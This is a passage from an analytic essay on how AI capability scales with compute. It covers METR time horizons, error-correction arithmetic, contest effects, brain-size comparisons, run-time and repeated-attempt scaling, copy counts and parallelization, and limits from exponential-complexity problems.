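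The test has too few long tasks to measure the more recent models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers analyse them. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier models. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

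METR has therefore not given exact horizons for some of the strongest models. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same month that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

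These doubling times give a rough idea of how task length depends on compute. Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year. If effective compute grew 14-fold a year over the same period, as in the figures Gundlach and colleagues use, task length followed a power law in effective compute with an exponent of about 0.5. A million times more effective compute would then make tasks roughly a thousand times longer. This return is sublinear, but it would turn a one-hour horizon into about half a working year. This calculation attributes all of the models' improvement to effective compute, including gains from training methods that companies introduced only recently, so the exponent for raw compute is probably lower.

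### Errors that a model can repair

The assumption that one mistake ruins the task is clearly false for most work. Programmers make mistakes all day and still finish their programs, because they notice most of the mistakes and fix them. Suppose a model makes an error at a fraction *e* of steps and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors. Only *e*(1 − *c*) of the steps then do lasting damage, and the length at 50 percent becomes

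*n* ≈ 0.69 / [*e*(1 − *c*)]

A model that makes an error in one step out of a hundred and repairs none of them gets through 69 steps. If it repairs 90 percent of its errors, it gets through about 690, and if it repairs 99 percent, about 6,900. A model can thus gain as much by learning to catch its mistakes as by making fewer of them. (Starting the whole task again is another remedy, if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.)

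So accuracy per step doesn't determine the length of tasks by itself. Small improvements in error correction can also have a large effect. Repairing 99 percent of errors instead of 98 halves the number left unrepaired, which doubles the length of task a system can complete. Correction helps most where mistakes are visible and easy to undo. It helps more, for example, with a bug that crashes a program than with a badly chosen research question, which may look fine for months.

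### Tasks that differ in difficulty

The steps are also not independent. Self-conditioning makes later steps worse than earlier ones, so models fail sooner than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty between tasks have the opposite effect. If a model's accuracy is 99.9 percent per step on half of its tasks and 98 percent on the other half, its average is 98.95 percent. A model with that accuracy on every task would complete 12 percent of 200-step tasks, but this one would complete 42 percent, because it would finish most of the easy half and almost none of the hard half.

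METR's results for GPT-5 show the same kind of split. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, the 137-minute horizon that METR originally gave GPT-5 implies a 63 percent chance of success on the shortest of these tasks and 40 percent on the longest, so GPT-5 should have succeeded all six times on at most about 6 percent of them. Success evidently depends a great deal on a task's particular content, and less on luck during the attempt than the model assumes.

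Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is also hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute. Ord's formula is still useful as a rough summary of many tasks, and it correctly implies that high reliability is much harder to reach than 50 percent reliability. But it can't be used to predict whether an agent will finish a particular job.

OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that the reliability problem is even worse than Ord's model implies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, citing *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how its researchers use the agents. If we take three hours as typical, Ord's formula implies a 50 percent horizon of about 160 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. But Naam's comparison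 with extrapolated horizons puts OpenAI's actual 80 percent horizon at only about 12 minutes. If both figures describe similar work, the agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model would predict from their success on long ones.

One explanation is that the agents cannot do some tasks, however short. If a fifth of all tasks contained something an agent could not do, the agent would never reach 80 percent success, even on tasks of a few minutes, though it might still finish half of the long ones.

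### A step beyond the model's ability

Impossible steps are a more serious objection than the other two, because they limit what better accuracy can achieve. Suppose a model slips at one step in a thousand, and another one in a thousand is beyond its ability. It then has a 50 percent chance of getting through 346 steps. Reducing the slips tenfold raises that to 630 steps, which is less than double, whereas it would make tasks ten times longer if no steps were impossible. Eliminating the slips altogether raises it only to 693.

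The performance of agents at OpenAI varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeed in 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. In an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A research project that depends on such a judgment can fail even if the model writes every line of code correctly.

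Models may gain abilities they lack today. METR rated models' attempts to design new evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". When a model gains the last ability a job requires, it can suddenly do the whole job, and skills it already had that were of little use on their own become useful. Returns to compute may therefore be very small for a while and then very large, and a smooth curve of average performance wouldn't show when the change will happen.

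### Contests

A small advantage can also have a large effect when the reward depends on beating somebody else. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. By the Elo formula, a gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. In a match of five games, it needs to win at least three. If we treat 94 percent as its chance of winning each game and ignore draws, its chance of winning the match is

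0.94<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.94<sup>4</sup> × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94<sup>3</sup> × 0.06<sup>2</sup> = 0.998

The three terms are the chances of winning exactly five, four and three games. Carlsen would win about one game in 17, but only one match in 500.

Komodo's advantage was already large in a single game. Much smaller ones also grow when the contest goes on long enough:

| Chance of winning one round | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
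|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | almost 100% |

Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many rounds, while a small advantage keeps adding up. An advantage half as large takes about four times as many rounds to become equally decisive. A chess game is a long series of moves, so, as Branwen points out, a player who is slightly better at choosing each move is almost certain to win.

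Some rewards depend so strongly on rank that a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results in a single round. A horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead gets the whole first prize. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen described the same pattern in labour markets. If a recording can reach everyone, listeners have little reason to buy the second-best singer's, so a small difference in talent can become a very large difference in income. The same could apply to software, which is at least as easy to copy as a recording.

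Branwen also mentions shipping companies, which keep only a few percent of their revenue as profit. A company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million makes a profit of $3 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1.5 percent, its profit rises to almost $4.5 million, an increase of nearly half. The company could instead lower its prices until its rivals lose money.

Real situations resemble these examples when rivals want the same prize, the better one can serve everybody, and the advantage lasts through many rounds. Financial trading fits fairly well, and so does searching for weaknesses in software that someone else is protecting. The resemblance is weaker when luck decides most of the outcome or the contest happens only once. Rivals can also copy a winning method after the first round, or join forces against the leader. Starting positions matter too, since a very strong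 chess engine can lose to a much weaker player if it starts without its queen. Similarly, an AI system slightly better at strategy than a government's advisers wouldn't automatically defeat a government with an army.

Much useful work is hardly a contest. A doctor who cures 2 percent more patients than a colleague does about 2 percent more good, and the colleague's patients get better too. Even in a contest, the winner's gain is larger than the benefit to everyone else. If a slightly better search engine takes the whole market, its owner becomes far richer, but its users get only slightly better results. The contest argument is therefore strong evidence that a modest lead in AI could bring a company or country a great deal of money or power, but much weaker evidence that it would make science or the economy as a whole advance much faster.

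### Differences between people

Branwen also cites humans as evidence that small differences matter. People's reaction times differ little, and most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Brain scans barely distinguish clever people from others. Yet differences in intelligence help predict who becomes rich, who commits crimes and who does important scientific research.

The physical differences between brains are small compared with the differences between computers. Most adults' brains are within about 20 percent of the average size. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for only around 6 percent of the variation in scores. Yet a few people publish hundreds of times as many scientific papers as a typical researcher, or earn thousands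 of times the average income.

Part of this spread probably comes from multiplication. Branwen suggests that scientific output may depend on the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Somebody who is 20 percent better than average in each of five qualities would then produce about 2.5 times as much as an average person. Intelligence also affects thousands of decisions over a lifetime, and its effect builds up while much of the luck cancels out.

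Achievement is partly a contest, so it exaggerates differences in what people contribute. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently. If either had never been born, the other would have received all the credit, but the world would still have had calculus at about the same time. Education, wealth and timing also multiply a person's results. The wide spread of achievement therefore doesn't show that a slightly better brain directly produces vastly more. It is also unclear which differences in ability count as small, since a person who can repeat seven digits backwards remembers more than twice as many as a person who can repeat three.

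### Brains of humans and other apes

Comparing species gives a wider range of brain sizes. The ape figures below are estimates from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work, and the others are Branwen's.

| Animal | Neurons | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 250,000 | 1/340,000 |
| House mouse | 71 million | 1/1,200 |
| Cat | 760 million | 1/113 |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 1/3 |
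| Gorilla | about 33 billion | 2/5 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| Elephant | 267 billion | 3 |

Branwen sees diminishing returns throughout this list. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is not 284 times as clever, and a cat has eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not eleven times as good at catching mice. Each additional neuron probably added less than the one before. Still, humans have remade much of the planet and travelled to the moon, while chimpanzees, with a third as many neurons, have done nothing comparable.

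Yudkowsky uses the same comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A human brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection nevertheless kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for several million years, so the benefits of greater mental ability must have continued to outweigh the energy it required. Natural selection also didn't get better at finding improvements during that time, so progress should have slowed almost to a halt if each improvement had been far harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky concludes that returns to cognitive investment did not diminish sharply between the level of apes and that of humans.

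The threefold increase in neurons from ape to human is only about half an order of magnitude. If extra compute had the same effect on an AI system as extra neurons had on apes, the sceptic's machine with a million times more compute would be about twelve such steps ahead. Nobody knows whether that comparison is sound, and according to several replies, the step from ape to human may have been unusual.

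Critics give culture much of the credit for human achievements. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the explorers Burke and Wills to show how much people depend on inherited knowledge. They starved in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating a local plant without the preparation that makes it safe, though the Yandruwandha people living there knew well how to prepare it. On this view, achievements such as reaching the moon depend on how much knowledge a society can accumulate, not on any single brain.

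But culture may itself depend on a small difference in ability. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. If it passes on 90 percent, total knowledge levels off at 10 units. At 99 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99.9 percent at 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the step-accuracy formula. Apes that were slightly better at teaching and imitation could have accumulated far more knowledge without being much better at solving problems alone. AI systems already learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can copy what they have learned exactly, so they may gain little from crossing this threshold.

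Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a different reply in 2018. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering partly because evolution never selected them for these skills. Once our ancestors had some of the necessary abilities for other reasons, a modest further change could have made a huge difference to technology. But AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would probably have found the easy improvements earlier. Christiano therefore expects AI to advance more smoothly than human technology did. This weakens the prediction of a sudden jump, but it leaves open how capable a much larger system would eventually become.

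The brains may also differ in design. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but about 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but left far less technology behind. Human children also take much longer to grow up than chimpanzees, so they have more time to learn, and only humans have full language. If such differences explain most of the gap between people and apes, tripling the number of neurons had a much smaller effect on its own. Herculano-Houzel's counts are some evidence against a radical redesign, since the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. But the counts do not measure how neurons are connected, and fairly small changes in those connections might have made language possible.

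## Using compute for longer thinking, more attempts and more copies

Unlike an ape with extra neurons, a company with extra chips can choose how to use them. It can train a larger model, let a model think for longer, have it attempt the same problem many times, or run many copies at once. So even if a million times more compute makes a system only modestly better at each task, the system could still complete far more tasks or finish them sooner. How much this helps depends mainly on whether anyone can recognise a good answer and whether the copies can divide the task among themselves.

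### Longer thinking

A developer can give a reasoning model more run-time compute simply by letting it write out more working. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a graph of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the logarithm of run-time compute. The points lay close to a straight line. According to Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale*, a hundred times more run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 percent to about 80. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points:

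*A* = *A*<sub>0</sub> + 30 log<sub>10</sub>(*C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *A* is the accuracy in percent with run-time compute *C*, and *A*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with the starting compute, *C*<sub>0</sub>. Ord found similar slopes for one of Anthropic's models on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI 1 puzzles. Other combinations of model and test had flatter slopes or levelled off below 80 percent.

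Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the straight line is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. If that curve is logistic, the odds of a correct answer follow a power law in compute. Raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a 16-fold increase for a hundredfold increase in compute. The exponent is therefore about 0.6, close to the one in the chess history. Another hundredfold increase would raise accuracy from 80 to 98.5 percent and cut errors from one in five answers to one in 65, which matters a great deal on long tasks.

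### Exchange rates between kinds of compute

A second graph in OpenAI's announcement plotted accuracy on the same test against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Using 100 times more compute raised accuracy from about 33 percent to 66 percent, half the slope of the first graph. Later figures for o3 fit the same trend, with accuracy rising from about 26 percent to 88 percent as compute grew 10,000 times. Ord concludes that a developer needs 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more at run time.

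Ord also compares both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute, and he estimates that a thousandfold increase at run time would have a similar effect. The table applies his rates to three sizes of gain:

| Pretraining compute | Run-time compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| 20 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
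| 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The pretraining column is the least certain. Ord bases it partly on Jones's work on Hex, but Jones found that it takes fifteen times as much search to match ten times as much training. At that rate, the column's last entry would be 225 instead of 1,000, and the million would fall to about 50,000.

Reinforcement learning was nevertheless good value at first, because companies had spent so little on it. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises that to only 10 percent. By July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining for its model Grok 4. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord calculates that the equivalent of another GPT-sized step would take a million times Grok 4's training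 compute, or about five years of the world's electricity production. He expected developers to depend increasingly on longer thinking instead, which users pay for every time they run the model.

Ord earlier analyzed where the gains came from when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models. Longer thinking accounted for 63 percent of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and for 82 and 92 percent on two other tests. The rest came from reinforcement learning, measured with the length of the answers held constant. But this split understates the value of reinforcement learning, which also taught the models to make use of longer thinking.

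Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper choice for tasks that a model can already do. It objects that Ord has very little data on reinforcement learning, and that the methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so answers that are expensive today may soon be cheap. Reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that it could not do before with any amount of thinking, and for those tasks longer thinking cannot replace the training.

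### How the exchange rates held up in 2026

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though not necessarily much. He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold, then perhaps tenfold again. The slowdown did not appear in the main measures. The ECI stayed on its earlier trend, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before. Ord had described pretraining as stalled, so his argument left out what became an important source of progress. His exchange rates may still be correct for the models he studied.

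Returns to longer thinking turned out to vary greatly between tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let each model submit as many answers as it liked. The last column of the table converts their average gains to a common rate:

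| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
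| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All of these rates are well below Ord's 30 points, partly because the steepest part of some curves falls within the usual budgets. TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its budget grew by little more than a third. HealthBench scores hardly rose even with a budget more than 600 times larger. The FrontierMath figure comes from twelve problems and varied widely between models.

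Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder problems and succeeded more consistently, but they did not always need fewer tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times more run-time compute thus made the time horizon seven times longer, a power law with an exponent of 0.65. Such gains are recent, since AISI had earlier found that many models soon got stuck and gained nothing from a larger budget.

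A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Some tests allow much smaller budgets, including WeirdML, which showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's analysis. According to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, agents on WeirdML spend at most a few dollars on work that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

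People still have one advantage when the budget is large. Ord observes that in METR's data on GPT-5 and earlier models, paying a programmer eight times as much buys a task about eight times as long, while the length of task an AI agent can complete grows more slowly as spending rises and eventually stops growing. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) likewise describes agents as ahead at low spending and people as ahead at high spending on most current tasks. AISI's results suggest that the point where people overtake agents is moving towards longer tasks, at least in cybersecurity.

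Using more tokens on a longer task is not in itself a sign of diminishing returns, because people also need more hours for longer tasks. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If an AI system needs ten times the tokens for a job that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour has not changed. METR's data support his point, since the longer tasks that models complete do not cost more relative to human labour than the shorter ones. Time horizons also doubled about every three months even under a spending limit of 1/32 of the human cost. Higher spending therefore doesn't explain most of the recent progress, though a company that spends more can exceed the trend.

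### More attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *q* of solving a problem in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
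| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

For a hard problem, returns are linear at first, since ten times as many attempts give almost ten times the chance of success. They diminish only once success becomes likely. Returns on a test with many problems can be logarithmic, because each problem has its own *q*. Ten attempts are enough to solve most problems with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, a hundred are enough for most of those with a 1 percent chance, and so on. If the test has about as many problems at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems.

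*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems models solve when they get up to 10,000 attempts at each one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9 percent of the faults in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it found a working repair for 56 percent, more than the 43 percent that the best system of the time repaired in one attempt. Using the weaker model repeatedly also cost less than using a stronger one once. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6 percent of the problems for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

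If every fault had been equally difficult, with a 15.9 percent chance of success each time, 20 attempts would have repaired 97 percent of them. The actual result shows how much difficulty varied. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, *c*, often follows the formula

ln *c* = *a* *k*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test. If we fit this to the two SWE-bench figures, *b* is about −0.21, and 10,000 attempts would solve about 76 percent. The first 250 attempts would add 40 points, and a further fortyfold increase only 20.

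Extra attempts don't help when the chance of success is zero. None of the eight models in an older family called Pythia solved any programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts, while extra attempts raised the share solved by another small model, Gemma-2B, from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent. Using compute for more attempts can therefore raise a low success rate, but some tasks first require a better model.

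### Recognising a correct answer

A correct answer among 10,000 is of little use unless somebody can identify it. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics problems in ordinary language. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 percent after 100 attempts to 98.4 percent after 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick the right answer by taking the most common one, by having a second model score the answers, and by combining the two methods. Even with the method that improved most over that range, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5 percent to 41.4 percent. Taking the most common answer cannot find a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts, because some wrong answers appear more often.

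A simple model shows how accurate a checker must be. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are really correct is

*q* / [*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)]

If the model is right once in a thousand attempts and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, only 9 percent of the accepted answers are correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 100,000, 99 percent of the accepted answers are correct. As problems get harder and the model is right less often, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts must fall in proportion to keep the accepted answers as reliable.

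This strongly favours formal proofs, which a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify step by step. Programmers can check software by running tests, but the tests may be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Of 122 contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected some correct programs. Most essays, business plans and research proposals have no automatic checker.

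When results can be checked reliably, a system with a low success rate can still produce valuable ones. Mathematicians can use a correct proof forever, however many failed attempts came before it. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. METR notes that OpenAI also reported how the chance of solving the problem varied with run-time compute.

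McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was correct. Splitting the budget raised scores from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the programming and mathematics tests. The two large gains would be hard to get in practice, because a doctor or student usually has no automatic way to tell which of ten attempts is right. On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting. Three of the newest did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt, probably because they can notice their mistakes and build on earlier work.

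### How many copies the chips could run

The chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Published figures rarely allow an exact count, but a few assumptions give a rough one:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The company uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model in 100 days | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second |
| It trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's team did for Chinchilla, at 6 operations per parameter and token | 0.9 trillion parameters |
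| Running the model takes 2 operations per parameter and token, the approximation that Brown and colleagues use for short texts | 6.3 million tokens per second |
| The chips are a third as efficient when they generate text as when they train | 2.1 million tokens per second |
| Each copy generates 50 tokens per second | 42,000 copies |

Each assumption could be wrong by a large factor. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If that fraction is a tenth, the same chips could run about ten times as many copies of a model this size. Very long texts need extra operations, which reduces the number of copies. The company would also have to stop using these chips for training and experiments.

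The number of human workers that the copies could replace is even less certain. Fifty tokens per second is about 15 times as fast as ordinary speech, and a copy can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. If each token were as useful as a spoken one, 42,000 copies would do the work of about 2.6 million people. But AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work in software or cybersecurity, far more than a person could speak in that time. At one million tokens per hour of human work, the copies would replace only about 32,000 full-time employees. That estimate is probably too low, since much of an agent's token count is text it reads, which takes less compute to process than text it writes.

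Under the same assumptions, the number of copies a developer can run grows with the square root of training compute if the developer follows Hoffmann's advice. With a hundred times more compute, the developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters. Each token then takes ten times as many operations, so if the training time is the same, the larger set of chips can run ten times as many copies of the larger model. Any improvement in the model's quality adds to this gain. A developer who keeps the old model can run a hundred times as many copies.

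### The parallelization penalty

A hundred researchers rarely make a hundred times as much progress as one. Some of them have the same idea, others wait for a colleague's result, and all of them spend time explaining their work. Economists often describe this loss with a power law. If *n* workers each work at speed *s*, their rate of progress is

*R* = *s* *n*<sup>*λ*</sup>

The exponent *λ* is 1 if there is no loss and smaller if there is. A well-known use of such a relation, mentioned in METR's note, is the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research and growth. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as many workers make ten times as much progress, and a million times as many make a thousand times as much. That is a large loss, but the gain is still far larger than the logarithmic gain in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle".

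Speed is outside the exponent because it shortens every part of the work, including the parts that have to happen in order. If all the members of a team think and communicate ten times faster, they finish in one week what used to take ten, with the same number of meetings and the same duplicated ideas. A hundred copies at normal speed make ten times as much progress as one copy. Ten copies at ten times the speed make 32 times as much, and a single copy at a hundred times the speed makes a hundred times as much. (This holds only for the thinking, since a faster mind does not make an experiment run faster.)

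Nobody knows the right exponent for AI systems. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts diminishing returns even from a million Einsteins, who would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. But it also lists advantages that human teams lack. A company can copy an AI that has knowledge the others need, and AI systems may be able to share memories directly. However, identical copies are probably more likely than different people to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

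Some early evidence comes from software. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), the programming company Cursor describes how it had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch in 2026. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". The experiment shows that many agents can cooperate on one large project, but without results from smaller groups on the same project, we can't estimate an exponent for the effect of group size.

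### Greenblatt's conversion

A developer can use extra compute to increase the number of copies, their speed and their quality at the same time. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, Greenblatt proposes one possible mixture for AI systems that already match top human experts. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession. A system equal to the thousandth-best software engineer in the world would become equal to the fiftieth-best. One already equal to the best would become as good as the best engineer among the populations of 20 Earths.

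The factor of three for copies is close to the square root of ten, which agrees with the calculation above for a developer who trains larger models. The estimate of quality is much more speculative. Greenblatt prefers to express it as about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, with "huge error bars". He bases this partly on GPT-4, which scored around one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people and had perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and o3 were similar on programming and mathematics contests. Comparisons using the Go program AlphaGo Zero give two to four standard deviations, and those using human brain size give two to six.

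On the IQ scale, 1.2 standard deviations equal 18 points. This is within the range of 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase found in direct IQ tests of AI models, and well below the proposed 50. The two estimates agree less closely than these numbers suggest, because Greenblatt's standard deviations measure variation among people within one profession, and he estimates them partly from tests of the general population.

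Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate AI research, a company will be able to run 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets the 50 by multiplying three for working all hours, five for faster thinking, two for better coordination and two for using cheaper models on easy parts, then rounding down from 60. A million times more effective compute would allow about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers (2.8 billion without his rounding). Each copy would be around six standard deviations better than the best people.

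Here the sceptic's millionfold gap produces much more than a slightly better version of the same thing. But this result depends on quality rising steadily far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. Greenblatt considers it plausible that in some fields the benefits of greater ability diminish sharply just above the human level. *Intermediate Superintelligence* expresses as much uncertainty about AI research, where a superintelligent system could be three times as productive as people or a thousand times.

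### A thousandfold increase spent in three ways

Suppose a company employs 1,000 identical AI researchers and its effective compute grows a thousandfold. It could run a million copies of the same researcher, or 100,000 copies at ten times the speed if running a copy ten times as fast takes ten times as much compute. Or it could apply Greenblatt's mixture three times, once for each tenfold increase in compute, which gives 27,000 copies at almost twice the speed, each 3.6 standard deviations better than before. The table shows the rate of progress relative to the original workforce. In the last row, *m* is the factor by which better quality multiplies what a researcher achieves at the same speed.

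| Use of the compute | Progress with exponent 0.5 | Progress with exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the copies | 32 times | 178 times |
| 100 times the copies, 10 times the speed | 100 times | 316 times |
| 27 times the copies, 2 times the speed, better quality | 10*m* times | 23*m* times |

With an exponent of 0.5, better quality has to make each researcher about three times as productive before Greenblatt's mixture beats running more copies, and ten times as productive before it beats the faster workforce. If each standard deviation of ability multiplies a researcher's output by 1.5, better quality makes each researcher 4.3 times as productive and the mixture comes second, but if each one doubles output, the gain is 12 times and the mixture comes first. Even a system that never got better at its individual tasks would gain a great deal from a thousandfold increase in compute,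 but the best use of that compute depends on how much ability matters in the field.

The speed in the second row may also take more compute than the example assumes. A model generates each token only after the one before it, so a company cannot make one copy think faster just by adding chips, and the fastest settings use chips inefficiently. If a tenfold speed-up took a hundred times more compute per copy, the company could run only ten times as many copies, and progress would be 32 times as fast, the same as if it had only added copies. Greenblatt's modest factor of 1.25 for each tenfold increase reflects a similar expectation that extra speed takes a lot of compute.

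A workforce that makes progress 32 times as fast as the original team finishes ten years of that team's work in just under four months. At 100 times the original rate, it needs about five weeks, provided the researchers never have to wait for anything except their own thinking.

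## What more thinking cannot speed up: hard problems, chaos and slow experiments

Researchers usually have to wait for things other than their own thinking. Cells take time to divide, and patients can take years to show whether a drug has helped them. Other problems are so hard that a thousandfold increase in compute barely increases how much of them anyone can solve. Still others depend on details of the world that no instrument can measure. Sceptics argue that these obstacles would hold back a superintelligent machine almost as much as they hold back people.

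### Problems that need exponentially many steps

In computational complexity theory, researchers study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through *n* cities. The best known method that always finds it takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A computer that can perform *S* steps can therefore handle

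*n* = log<sub>2</sub> *S*

cities. A thousand times more compute adds log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about ten, to that number. The table compares this with two problems whose cost grows more slowly:

| Steps for size *n* | Largest *n* with 10<sup>15</sup> steps | With 1,000 times the compute | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 32 million | 1 billion | 32 billion |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
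| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 50 | 60 | 70 |

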